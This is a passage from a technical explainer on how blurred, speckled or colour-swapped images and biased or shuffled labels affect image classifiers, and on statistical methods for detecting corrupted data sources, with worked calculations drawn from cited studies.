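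*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian blur to imitate an out-of-focus sensor or a moving subject. The imitation is rough, because a lens out of focus spreads each point of light into a disc and steady motion spreads it into a line. If the camera moves by 8 pixels during the exposure, each recorded pixel is the plain average of 8 neighbours in a row. Stripes across that row with a period of 8 pixels then average to exactly zero, so dividing out the blur cannot recover them, even with perfect precision. Defocus also varies within a picture, depending on the distance to each object. For this reason ImageNet-3DCC, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues review, uses the geometry of the scene and has separate versions for near and far focus. Software can also blur pictures, for example when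 it enlarges a thumbnail to the size a network expects.

### Dead pixels

If a is the probability that a pixel turns black and b the probability that it turns white, each pixel v in the 2019 experiments becomes

0 with probability a, 255 with probability b, and v otherwise, with a + b = 0.3.

Engineers call this salt-and-pepper noise. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues give faulty sensors and bit errors in transmission as its causes.

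A dead pixel on a sensor appears at the same position in every photograph the camera takes. Konstantinov and Lampert drew new positions for each picture, which resembles a transmission error more than a broken sensor.

Damaged pixels are easier to find when they are in the same positions in every photograph, because the photographs can be compared. Over 500 photographs from one camera, a pixel stuck at white always has the same value, while a healthy one changes with the scene. Even if a healthy pixel were pure white in one photograph out of twenty, the chance of it being white in ten in a row would be about one in ten trillion. A pixel stuck at white also shows up in a single photograph taken with the lens covered. When the positions change from picture to picture, each position is damaged in about 150 of the 500, and none stands out. The comparison requires pictures from the same camera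 that haven't been cropped or resized, so it would be little use on photographs gathered from Flickr.

Whether the positions are fixed hardly matters for repairing a single picture, though. In the one-pixel example, nobody could tell which pale pixels had once been dark. A whole picture provides more evidence because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a white speck on dark fur stands out.

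The standard repair is a median filter. It takes the 3 × 3 patch around each pixel, sorts the nine values and keeps the fifth. Suppose that the damage is split evenly, so that each pixel turns black with probability 0.15 and white with probability 0.15, and that no healthy pixel is pure black or white. The fifth value is then a black speck only if at least five of the nine pixels turned black. The probability of this is

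Σ C(9, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of nine. The terms are 0.00499, 0.00059, 0.00004 and two that are negligible, which makes 0.0056. White specks are equally likely to win, so the filter outputs a damaged value 1.1% of the time. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet-50, about 15,000 damaged pixels become about 565.

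The even split matters because black and white specks go to opposite ends of the sorted list, which leaves the healthy pixels in the middle. If all the specks were white, the filter would fail 9.9% of the time. Konstantinov and Lampert say only that the pixels become pure black or white and do not give the split.

The filter removes fine detail because it also replaces the healthy pixels. A whisker one pixel wide fills only three of the nine places in a patch, so the filter replaces it with background. The corner of a square fills four places and gets rounded off. A straight edge survives because a pixel beside it has six of the nine places on its own side. With 5 × 5 patches, the filter would output a damaged value only about once in 30,000 pixels, but it would also erase lines two pixels wide.

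A better repair replaces only the pixels that are pure black or pure white, using the median of their undamaged neighbours, and leaves the other 70% unchanged. It fails when all eight neighbours of a damaged pixel are damaged too, which has probability 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. That is about one pixel in the whole 224 × 224 picture. The method's weakness is that it treats every pure black or white pixel as damaged, even where the picture really is that colour, as in overexposed snow around a polar bear. It also misses specks if someone resized or compressed the picture after the damage, because they have blended into their surroundings and are no longer pure black or white.

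### Swapped colour channels

Swapping the red and blue channels turns a pixel (R, G, B) into (B, G, R). Repeating the swap restores the original values exactly.

Pure red, (255, 0, 0), becomes pure blue, (0, 0, 255). The swap also changes brightness. The usual formula for turning a colour picture grey is

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

with weights that follow the eye's sensitivity. Pure red has a brightness of 76 and pure blue only 29. In general the swap changes Y by 0.185(B − R), so orange fur with the values (200, 110, 40) gets darker by about 30 steps and a blue sky gets lighter. Converting the pictures to grey with this formula therefore does not get rid of the fault.

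If the learner replaces the red and blue values of every pixel with their average, (R + B)/2, a picture with those channels swapped becomes identical to its original, so nobody has to find out which pictures were swapped. However, the learner can then no longer tell an orange fox from a blue one by colour.

Channels usually get swapped because two programs store them in different orders. Among common image libraries, OpenCV loads colour pictures as blue, green, red, while Pillow uses red, green, blue. Passing a picture from one to the other without converting the order exchanges red and blue. Trained networks also require a particular order. The Keras version of ResNet-50, for instance, needs blue first, and its preparation step converts pictures that have red first. Skipping that step, or running it on pictures that OpenCV has already loaded with blue first, produces the 2019 corruption.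 The program doesn't crash, because the array has the same shape and range of values in either order.

Swapping the colour channels back works only on pictures whose channels were swapped. If a source swapped the channels in half of its pictures, swapping them again in every picture repairs that half and damages the other, so half are still corrupted. To avoid this, the learner needs a record of which program handled each file, or a way to judge each picture separately. Even a correct repair can leave a small loss if the swapped picture was saved as a JPEG, which usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness.

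### Training on partly damaged pictures

Repair is worthwhile only if the damage hurts the model. In a study first published as a 2025 conference paper, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center measured the effect by damaging a growing share of a training set. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, used another 5,000 to choose the best version of the model, and tested it on 10,000 more. Trained on clean pictures, the network reached about 93% accuracy.

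The experimenters damaged 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training pictures with blur, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel value. They used three strengths of each kind of damage and trained ten networks for every setting. They then tested the networks on clean pictures and on pictures that all had the same kind and strength of damage as the damaged training pictures.

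| | Salt-and-pepper noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 5%, 10% or 20% of pixels | σ = 0.5, 1 or 2 |
| Clean test, some or all training pictures damaged | about 92% at the weakest strength, 91% at the strongest | about 92% at the weakest strength, lower at the other two |
| Damaged test, clean training | about 25% at the strongest | about 20% at the strongest |
| Damaged test, 10–20% of training pictures damaged | about 91% at every strength | about 90% at σ = 0.5 and 1, above 80% at σ = 2 |

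As the share of training pictures with Gaussian noise grew, accuracy on clean pictures held steady at the weakest noise strength and fell at the other two. For all three kinds of damage, most of the gain in accuracy on damaged test pictures came from damaging the first 5% of the training pictures (2,250 of 45,000). Beyond about 10%, accuracy on damaged pictures barely changed.

When training pictures are damaged by accident, accuracy on clean test pictures is the result that matters. Salt-and-pepper noise barely reduced it, even when the noise affected the whole training set. Blur reduced it more, but the size of the loss is unclear. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues write that networks trained with the two stronger blurs "drop around 20%", which could mean a loss of 20 percentage points or a fall to 20%. A loss of 20 points fits better with their conclusion that the damage has little effect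 on clean accuracy, though it would still be a large loss.

Relative to picture width, a σ of 2 is a stronger blur here than the σ of 6 used in 2019. It is 6% of the width of a 32-pixel picture, while a σ of 6 is under 3% of the width of a 224-pixel one. The share of damaged pixels is lower, at 20% compared with 30% in 2019. Preliminary runs with 40% damaged pixels, and with a σ of 4, gave the same overall pattern.

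Blur does more harm than salt-and-pepper noise, probably because it removes fine detail from every picture. A network trained only on blurred pictures has no chance to learn how to use the fine detail in sharp test pictures. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels unchanged and alters different ones in each picture, so over many pictures the network sees every part of an animal intact.

If all the training pictures are blurred, a simple remedy is to blur the sharp test pictures by the same amount before the model classifies them, so that they match the training set. The damaged test in this study was the same situation, and its accuracy was above 80% even at the strongest blur. The test pictures lose fine detail, but the model had not learned to use it.

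Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues attribute the gains on damaged pictures to regularization, meaning that a little noise stops the network from fitting the training set too closely. But regularization should also help on clean pictures, where accuracy stayed level or fell. The training damage always matched the test damage in kind and strength, so the networks may have learned only to handle that one kind, which would fit the results better. The study did not test blur-trained networks on noise or the reverse, but there is reason to expect little transfer, because Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to others.

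The study also tested only one convolutional network. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) notes that vision transformers often lose less accuracy than convolutional networks under such damage, so the fall to 20% or 25% may be unusually steep. The paper adds that most such comparisons also varied the training method, which makes it hard to say what causes the difference.

### Learning from class averages

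A network can learn from pictures much more heavily damaged than these. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) gave each pixel in the training pictures a probability p of being replaced with a random grey value. They left the labels correct and tested on clean pictures. They used three sets of small grey pictures, each with ten classes: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (old Japanese characters). The networks were fully connected, with three hidden layers of 128 units.

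At p = 0.75, when a person can hardly make out anything in the training pictures, the networks still correctly classified 80% to 90% of clean digit images and 70% to 80% of clean clothing and character images. Accuracy did not fall to the 10% expected from guessing until p was close to 1.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that near p = 1 the network compares the test picture with the average training picture of each class and chooses the class whose average is most similar. This very simple method is called a nearest-centroid classifier. The researchers had expected to find some complicated way of removing the noise.

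The derivation starts from the known result that when an extremely wide network is trained to minimise squared error, its output for a test picture is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on how similar the test picture is to each training picture and how similar the training pictures are to one another, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. For pictures of d pixels, all rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, this similarity depends on the overlap, which is the average over all pixels of the product of the two pictures' values.

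Damage changes this overlap in a predictable way. Only a share 1 − p of a training picture's pixels survive, so its overlap with a clean test picture is on average 1 − p times what it was, plus a random error of about 1/√d. At p = 1 nothing of the originals is left. The training pictures are then interchangeable, and the network has no reason to treat one differently from another. Just below p = 1, the small surviving overlaps are the only systematic difference between the classes, and every training picture in a class counts equally. Adding up a test picture's overlaps with all the pictures of a class gives the same result as taking its overlap with their average and multiplying by their number. The score of class i is therefore proportional to

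(1 − p) × (1/d) Σ xₖ(mᵢₖ − mₖ),

where the sum runs over the pixels k, xₖ is the test picture's value, mᵢₖ is the average over the clean training pictures of class i, and mₖ is the average over all of them.

In an example with four pixels and two classes, the class A average is (0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.8) and the class B average is its negative, so the overall average is zero. A test picture (1, 1, −1, −1) has an overlap of (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 0.6 with A and −0.6 with B. At p = 0.95 these overlaps shrink to 0.03 and −0.03, but the picture is still classified as A unless the random error is larger than the gap between them.

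The random error shrinks because it averages out over pixels and over pictures. With n training pictures per class, it is about 1/√(dn). Let s be the overlap between a test picture and its class average, so that the surviving signal is (1 − p)s. The squared ratio of signal to error is then

(1 − p)² d n s².

If p = 0.97, the pictures have 784 pixels as in MNIST, and s is 0.3, the signal is 0.009. With one picture per class, the error is 0.036, four times the signal, so a single picture is nearly useless. With 400 per class, the error falls to 0.0018, a fifth of the signal, so 400 pictures are enough. By the same formula, halving the share of surviving pixels quadruples the number of pictures the learner needs. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied the number of pictures and of pixels, the measured ratio rose almost exactly as predicted, with a slope of 1.03 on logarithmic axes where the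 theory gives 1.

This assumes that the labels are correct and that the noise affects every pixel independently and with the same distribution. The theory covers fully connected networks of infinite width, trained on squared error, at values of p close to 1. It does not depend on the number of layers, most choices of activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) or whether the random values are uniform, normal or something else. Equal class sizes simplify the formulas but are not essential. Rescaling the pictures matters more, because without it the sign of the score can reverse for some networks, which would then favour the least similar class.

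To check the theory, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks 2,048 units wide on 4,000 pictures. Above p = 0.9, the centroid rule closely matched the networks' accuracy. As p fell below 0.9, the networks increasingly outperformed the rule, so they were using more than class averages. How well the rule works depends on the data. The average handwritten zero looks like a zero, but animals photographed from different angles and against different backgrounds would average to a brownish smudge, so 70% accuracy on clothing at p = 0.8 doesn't imply similar accuracy on photographs.

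The dead pixels of 2019 are nearly this kind of noise, with black and white in place of random greys, but 30% is far below the range where the centroid rule takes over. Averages still help explain why dead pixels are easier to learn from than blur. If they are split evenly between black and white, a pixel whose clean class average is m averages 0.7m + 0.3 × 127.5 after the damage. Two places with averages of 100 and 200 end up at about 108 and 178. The contrast is weaker, but nothing is missing from the average picture, and more training pictures make it more accurate. Averaging blurred pictures gives a blurred picture, however many there are. Sensor pixels that are dead at fixed positions leave holes at those positions in every class average, and swapped channels give an average with its channels swapped.

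### When damage is useful practice

Whether damage makes a training set faulty depends on the pictures the model will be used on. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at 21 levels of noise and tested each at levels from none to complete. Networks did best when the training noise was about the same as the test noise. On noisy digits, networks trained on clean digits did worse than those trained on noisy ones. If the noise in deployment is unknown and every level is equally likely, the best single training level they found was replacing about 65% of the pixels.

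That result is compatible with the German Aerospace Center's finding that 10% is enough, because the two percentages measure different things. Tahmassebpur and colleagues damaged every training picture and varied the strength of the damage, while Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues kept the strength equal to that of the test and varied how many pictures were damaged. Together, the experiments suggest matching the strength of the damage expected in deployment and applying it to a modest share of the training pictures, which also leaves enough clean ones to protect accuracy on clean tests.

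With random noise, it can help to make the training pictures resemble the test pictures, but adding specks to the test pictures to match the training set does not help. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that, whatever noise level a network was trained at, it was always most accurate on clean test pictures. Blurring the test pictures can help a network trained on blurred ones, because blur removes detail that the network never learned to interpret, while specks only hide pixels that it could have used.

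The same choice comes up when the noise is real and an engineer could filter it out. *Learning from Noise* (2025) studied event cameras, which report changes in brightness at single pixels instead of taking whole pictures. Networks trained with added noise did better on noisy recordings than networks trained on filtered data, even with the best filter settings. The advantage grew as the filter became stricter, which is consistent with filters removing signal along with noise, as a median filter does when it erases whiskers. If the pictures in deployment will be speckled anyway, leaving some specks in the training set may be better than removing them all.

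Pictures that arrive damaged are still a poor substitute for clean ones damaged deliberately during training. In their experiment with noise in both training and testing, Tahmassebpur and colleagues added new noise each time a training picture was used, which anyone with the clean originals can do. A damaged source supplies only one fixed version of each picture, which a large network can memorise, including the noise. The damage may also differ in kind or strength from the damage found in deployment. The benefits of training on damaged pictures also depend on people having labelled them before the damage, or having still been able to see what was in them.

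Training on damaged images also helps only if the network can change in response. In both studies the whole network learned from the damaged images, but in the 2019 experiments only the linear classifier did. It can adjust how much weight each feature gets, but it can't change how the fixed ResNet-50 responds to specks. Salt-and-pepper noise that lowers a trainable network's accuracy by one or two points might therefore lower it much more in the 2019 setting. A larger fixed network is not an easy fix, since Wang and colleagues found that bigger models gained very little robustness for the computing power they need.

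Swapped colour channels are the least useful kind of damage to train on. Training on a mixture of correct and swapped pictures pushes a network to ignore the difference between red and blue, which helps only if the deployed system might receive swapped pictures too. If a model has to tell brown fur from grey, fixing the program that loads the pictures would be better.

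## Which checks detect which corruption

Checking the inputs alone or the labels alone cannot detect shuffled labels, because shuffling changes only how a source pairs the two. The other five corruptions each change the inputs or the labels enough for a simpler check to detect them. The table lists four checks in order of increasing effort. Its entries apply when the corruption affects every example in a source and the learner has a clean reference set.

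| Corruption | Count the labels | Compare the inputs | Compare predictions with labels | Measure discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Shuffled labels | no | no | yes | yes |
| Permuted features | no | yes | usually | usually |
| Blur | no | yes | if it affects the task | if it affects the task |
| Dead pixels | no | yes | if it affects the task | if it affects the task |
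| Red and blue swapped | no | yes | if colour matters | if colour matters |

### Counting labels and comparing inputs

If 40% of the reference set is labelled "black" and a source is 100% "black", the count alone is suspicious. Partial label bias is harder to notice. If class 1 has a clean share of π and a random fraction p of all labels is overwritten with class 1, its share rises by p(1 − π). With π = 0.4 and p = 0.2, the share goes from 40% to 52%. Two clean groups of 500 typically differ by about 3 points, so a gap of 12 stands out. With π = 0.9 and the same p, the share only goes from 90% to 92%, and two clean groups of 500 typically differ by that much by chance.

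The learner can compare a source's inputs with the reference set by checking the mean and standard deviation of each feature. The 2019 experiments had 59 sources and 100 features, so there are 5,900 means to compare, and some gaps will look large by chance. A threshold of 4.5 standard errors, or about 0.28 standard deviations of the feature, would raise a false alarm in roughly one experiment in 25. The learner can also train a classifier to tell the source's inputs from the reference inputs. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing on new examples, the inputs differ.

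The original pictures, if the learner has them, also help to identify the fault. Dead pixels give a single picture a large share of pure black and white. A channel swap may take more pictures to notice. Suppose red is 8 steps brighter than blue in the average clean photograph, with a standard deviation of 25 between photographs. Swapping the channels in all 500 photographs changes the average from +8 to −8, which is 10 standard errors. Swapping them in a fifth of the photographs only lowers it to 4.8, a change of about 2 standard errors, which chance could explain.

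Shuffled labels pass all these checks. Shuffling doesn't change the 500 photographs, so checks on the inputs can't detect it. It does reorder the list of 500 labels, but if the examples were already in random order, the new order is as likely as the old one, and no statistic computed from the labels alone can distinguish them. Doing both checks therefore doesn't help. The exception is a file whose original order was meaningful. For example, if a source had listed all its black animals first, shuffling would break up that run of "black" labels.

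Input checks can also flag harmless changes. In *FLEA*, a paper on learning from unreliable sources, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) looked for a measure of the difference between two data sources that a learner can estimate from a limited sample and that guarantees similar classifiers whenever the sources look similar. They note that classical two-sample tests, such as the t-test, lack this guarantee, and that several well-known distances between distributions, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, require too much data to estimate.

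### Comparing predictions with labels

The simplest check on inputs and labels together is to train a model on the reference set, apply it to a source and count how often its predictions differ from the source's labels. In the one-pixel example, the model would learn the rule "dark means black", and its predictions would differ from 16% of clean labels and 50% of fully shuffled ones. With 500 examples, these figures vary by chance by only about 2 points.

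This check can fail when one class is rare. If 10% of animals are black, a model that always predicts "not black" has a 10% error rate against the labels both before and after a shuffle. Having the model rank the photographs and measuring its AUC avoids this problem, because AUC falls to about 0.5 after a full shuffle, whatever the base rate.

The learner can also detect a full shuffle without a reference set, by cross-validating within the source. A model trained on part of a shuffled source predicts the remaining labels no better than a constant answer does. That result is suspicious if models trained on other sources do well at the same task. Cross-validation doesn't detect label bias, where the model gets a perfect score by always answering 1, or permuted features, where a linear model does as well as on clean data.

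### Discrepancy

A model trained on the reference set tests one rule, but the source might mislead the learner towards a different one. Discrepancy measures the worst case over all the rules that the learner could choose. Konstantinov and Lampert define it, for a source S and a reference set T, as

d(S, T) = max |err_S(h) − err_T(h)| over all h in H,

where H is the set of available predictors and err_S(h) is the share of examples in S that h gets wrong. They use it to decide how much weight each source gets in training.

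The one-pixel example has four possible rules: "dark means black", "pale means black", "always black" and "always not black". Two of them are enough for the calculation, because a rule and its opposite have gaps of the same size.

| Source | Error of "dark means black" | Error of "always black" | Discrepancy from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 60% | 0 |
| Label bias | 52% | 0% | 0.60 |
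| Shuffled labels | 50% | 60% | 0.34 |
| Dark and pale exchanged | 84% | 60% | 0.68 |
| Dead pixels | 26% | 60% | 0.10 |

For label bias, the rule learned from the reference set shows a gap of 36 points, but "always black" shows one of 60.

With 100 features, the learner can't list all the rules. Konstantinov and Lampert instead flip every label in one of the two datasets, merge the datasets and fit a single classifier. This works because a prediction that is wrong for a label is right for the opposite label. If S′ is the source with its labels flipped, then err_S(h) = 1 − err_S′(h), and therefore

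err_S(h) − err_T(h) = 1 − [err_S′(h) + err_T(h)].

The gap is largest when the sum in brackets is smallest. If the two datasets are the same size, the sum is twice the error on the merged data, so the classifier with the lowest error on that data gives the discrepancy. If the sizes differ, the learner weights the examples so that each dataset gets half the total weight. The absolute value can be dropped if H contains the opposite of every predictor.

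In this example, the reference set is 500 clean photographs and the source is 500 photographs with shuffled labels. Flipping the source's labels gives 144 dark "black", 96 dark "not black", 156 pale "black" and 104 pale "not black". Adding the reference set brings these counts to 324, 156, 176 and 344, in the same order. The best rule is "dark means black", which misclassifies 156 + 176 = 332 of the 1,000 photographs. The discrepancy is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.332 = 0.336, as in the table.

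Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Konstantinov and Lampert minimise the squared error instead. Any classifier's gap between the two datasets is at most their measured discrepancy, so an imperfect fit can underestimate the discrepancy.

Small samples cause the opposite error. After the flip, the labels from two clean sources conflict, so the merged labels are close to random. But an unregularized least-squares fit with 100 features still matches about 63% of 1,000 random labels, which gives a discrepancy of 0.26 between two clean sources. Fitting the classifier on half of each dataset and measuring the gap on the other half removes this effect.

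If the correct label is a fixed function f of the features and f is in H, the discrepancy caused by wrong labels equals the share of labels that are wrong. It can't be larger, because changing one label changes a predictor's number of errors by at most one. The predictor f reaches this limit because it makes no errors on clean data and is wrong on every changed label. The share of wrong labels is 1 − π for label bias and, on average, 2π(1 − π) for shuffling. If the corruption affects only a fraction p of the source, both values are multiplied by p.

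| Base rate π | Label bias | Shuffling | Label bias, p = 0.2 | Shuffling, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Label bias is far easier to detect than shuffling when class 1 is rare. When class 1 is very common, both are hard to detect, label bias more so. In the one-pixel example, shuffling gave 0.34 instead of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 because the pixel doesn't fully determine the label. Label bias still gave its full value of 0.60 because "always black" is enough to detect it.

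Discrepancy can miss faults that don't matter for the task, such as a channel swap when the task is to tell whether an animal is black. That is reasonable for a learner who only wants a good model for that task, but an engineer looking for the bug should also compare the inputs.

A source with private data can take part too. If the learner can share the reference set, each source can compute its own discrepancy and send back one number. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using trusted hardware to ensure that the source computes it correctly. If the reference set is also private, the learner can fit the classifier by requesting gradients from the source, which are the directions in which its data would change the model.

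### Training loss and memorisation

Checking training loss requires no reference set, but it is useful only before the network memorizes the labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 with all the labels replaced by random ones. A small version of the image-recognition network Inception reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.8% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, a larger version matched 95% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. High final accuracy on the training set is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

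These networks are also useless for measuring discrepancy directly on the training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes, in discussing the random-label results, that such learning algorithms do not have a simple model class. A network that can fit any labels would fit a merged and flipped dataset perfectly, so the discrepancy would be 1 for every pair of sources, clean or not. The linear models of 2019 don't have this problem because they can't fit every set of labels.

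The order in which a network learns is more informative. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, many examples were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With random inputs or labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise exceptions later. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) summarises a theory of why this happens in deep networks without nonlinear steps. In that theory, training picks up the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, and noise only late.

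Suppose a training set has 100 nearly identical photographs of gorillas, 90 labelled "black" and 10 "not black". Early in training, the network can't tell them apart and gives each a 90% chance of being black. The logistic loss is then −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for a correct label and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for a wrong one, so the wrong labels are easy to spot. Once the network has memorised all 100 labels, every loss is close to zero, so the wrong ones no longer stand out. *Deep Bilevel Learning* (Jenni and Favaro, 2018) reports that a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomised eventually matched 97% of the training labels, and its accuracy on clean test pictures was 45%.

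Even early in training, the method works only if the wrong labels are a minority among similar examples. Under label bias, the share of polar bears labelled "black" in the merged data equals q, the corrupted share. If q = 0.4, the early loss is 0.92 for a wrong label and 0.51 for a correct one. If q = 0.6, the two losses swap, and discarding high-loss examples would remove the correct labels. A correctly labelled image can also have high loss because the animal is unusual or the picture is blurred.

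### Wrong labels that fit the picture

The contrast between low and high loss also disappears when people label pictures after the damage. An annotator who sees only a blurred photograph may mistake a dog for a cat, and the wrong label then fits the blurred picture. In the 2019 experiments, the labels were assigned before the damage, so they stayed correct.

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) built a set of tests for label errors that depend on the individual example. They damaged clean pictures in known ways and had several trained classifiers predict the label of each damaged picture. For each picture, they used the prediction of one randomly chosen classifier as the training label. The 90 settings cover CIFAR-10, MNIST and Adult, a table of census data.

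The CIFAR-10 experiments compared ordinary training with two methods that rely on loss. Co-Teaching trains two networks together, and each picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from. DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses, treats the examples under the higher-loss curve as probably mislabelled, and ignores their labels. The first row of the table is an older benchmark in which imperfect models labelled clean pictures. In every row, the networks trained on clean pictures with wrong labels. The figures show accuracy on clean test pictures.

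| Origin of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models, clean pictures | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Heavy pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

The first three rows have nearly the same share of wrong labels. Ordinary training does almost as well on the new errors as on the old ones, but Co-Teaching loses more than 20 points. At noise rates of 10% to 20%, the two benchmarks give similar results, so only heavy noise causes this failure.

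Islam and colleagues explain that a wrong label that matches a damaged picture is as easy to fit as a correct one, so the losses no longer form two separate groups. When the networks trained on the low-contrast pictures themselves, Co-Teaching fell further, to 22.1%. But the match between wrong labels and damaged pictures can't be the whole explanation, since Co-Teaching also failed on clean pictures, which the wrong labels don't match.

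The concentration of errors in one class probably matters too. Under Gaussian noise, the share of pictures labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label showed a frog. In the older benchmark, the class that grew most, "truck", rose by only 8 points. When pictures from all the other classes are mislabelled as one class, the corruption is close to label bias, where wrong labels can outnumber right ones and reverse the losses. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers used for labelling may also have influenced which class grew most.

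### Checking an example against its neighbours

One way to look for wrong labels without training a new model is to compare each example with similar ones. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) tested SimiFeat, an existing method of this kind, in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*. In object detection, each label belongs to a box drawn around one object in a picture. The researchers cut out each box, used a pretrained network to turn it into a list of numbers, and found the 10 most similar boxes.

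The method then scores how well the box's label matches the labels of its neighbours. If eight neighbours are cars and two are vans, the label "car" scores 0.8/√(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.97 and "van" scores 0.24. It estimates the share of correct labels in each class, uses this to set a threshold for the class, and flags the boxes that score below it.

Sieberichs and colleagues measured success with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged examples that are wrong) and recall (R, the share of wrong examples that the method flags). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect method scores 1. They added errors to CIFAR-10 and to a cleaned version of VOC2012 with about 17,000 pictures and 43,000 bounding boxes.

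| Dataset | Added error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% of labels replaced at random | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% of labels moved to the next class | 0.81 |
| VOC2012 | 40% of labels replaced at random | about 0.95 |
| VOC2012 | more than 10% of labels moved to the next class | falls to about 0.6 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are for a ResNet-34 network. On VOC2012, moving labels to the next class relabeled many people as potted plants. People make up almost half of the boxes and potted plants are rare, so the wrong potted plant labels far outnumbered the correct ones, and the method misjudged how many labels in each class were wrong.

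A high F1 score at a 40% error rate is weak evidence that a method works on ordinary datasets, where errors are rare. Suppose a method flags 90% of wrong labels and 4% of correct ones. If 40% of labels are wrong, its F1 is 0.92. If 1% are wrong, most of the labels it flags are correct and its F1 is 0.31. Sieberichs and colleagues found the same problem on the cleaned VOC2012 before they added any errors. ResNet-34 flagged 4,671 boxes, but when they inspected these, they found only 48 wrong. The best of the five networks in this respect flagged 1,794, of which 39 were wrong. Most of the false alarms were objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture.

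The method was much worse at finding misplaced boxes than wrong labels. A box that is slightly off still shows mostly the same object, so its neighbours hardly change. ResNet-34 was the weakest network for finding wrong labels but did well on misplaced boxes. DINOv2-ViT-L/14, a large network that groups pictures strongly by meaning, did worst on misplaced boxes.

Sieberichs and colleagues also checked KITTI, a driving dataset with 51,853 boxes and an unknown number of real errors. The five networks together found 1,195 wrong labels, but no single network found more than 655. Most of these errors came from one ambiguous class, "Don't Care", which marks regions to ignore during training but often contains recognisable objects. The method is still useful for choosing which boxes to review by hand first, because it processed VOC2012 in 5 to 16 minutes.

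When a whole source is corrupted, the result of comparing a photograph with its neighbours depends on where the neighbours come from. In a source with full label bias, every photograph's label matches those of its neighbours in the same source, so the learner has to use neighbours from the reference set or other sources.

### What the source adds

Knowing which source an example came from can greatly change the estimated chance that it is corrupted. *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with ten equally large sources, one of which corrupts half of its examples. An example from an unknown source has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of being corrupted. The chance is 50% if the example comes from the bad source and zero if it comes from any other.

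Knowing a label's source also makes other evidence more useful. Suppose a model's prediction differs from 10% of clean labels and 50% of corrupted ones. If 5% of all labels are corrupted, then a label that differs from the prediction and whose source is unknown has a 0.025/(0.025 + 0.095) = 21% chance of being corrupted. If the label comes from a bad source, where half the labels are corrupted, the chance is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) = 83%.

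Finding the bad source is much easier than finding the bad examples. The model disagrees with 30% of the labels in the bad source and 10% in the others. With 500 examples per source, the 10% rate typically varies by 1.3 points by chance, so a source at 30% clearly stands out.

Capstick and colleagues apply this idea during training. They record each source's recent losses and raise its counter whenever its average loss is more than 0.8 standard deviations above the average of the others. Otherwise they lower the counter, but never below zero. If all the sources are clean and their losses are normally distributed, a source exceeds this limit about 21% of the time, so its counter rarely gets far above zero. In a demonstration with five sources, the method reduced the influence of noisier sources sooner than that of less noisy ones. When the limit was too high, it missed some noisy sources.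 It also can't identify noisy sources if all of them are equally noisy.

Without a reference set, the learner can compare the sources with one another, as long as more than half are clean. Iofinova and colleagues measure how different each pair of sources is. Suppose there are five sources and two are corrupted. For each source, their method lists its differences from all five, including zero for itself, and takes the third smallest. This value is small for a clean source, because it is close to itself and to two other clean ones. A corrupted source is far from all three clean ones, so its value is large even if the two corrupted sources are identical. The method keeps the three sources with the smallest values.

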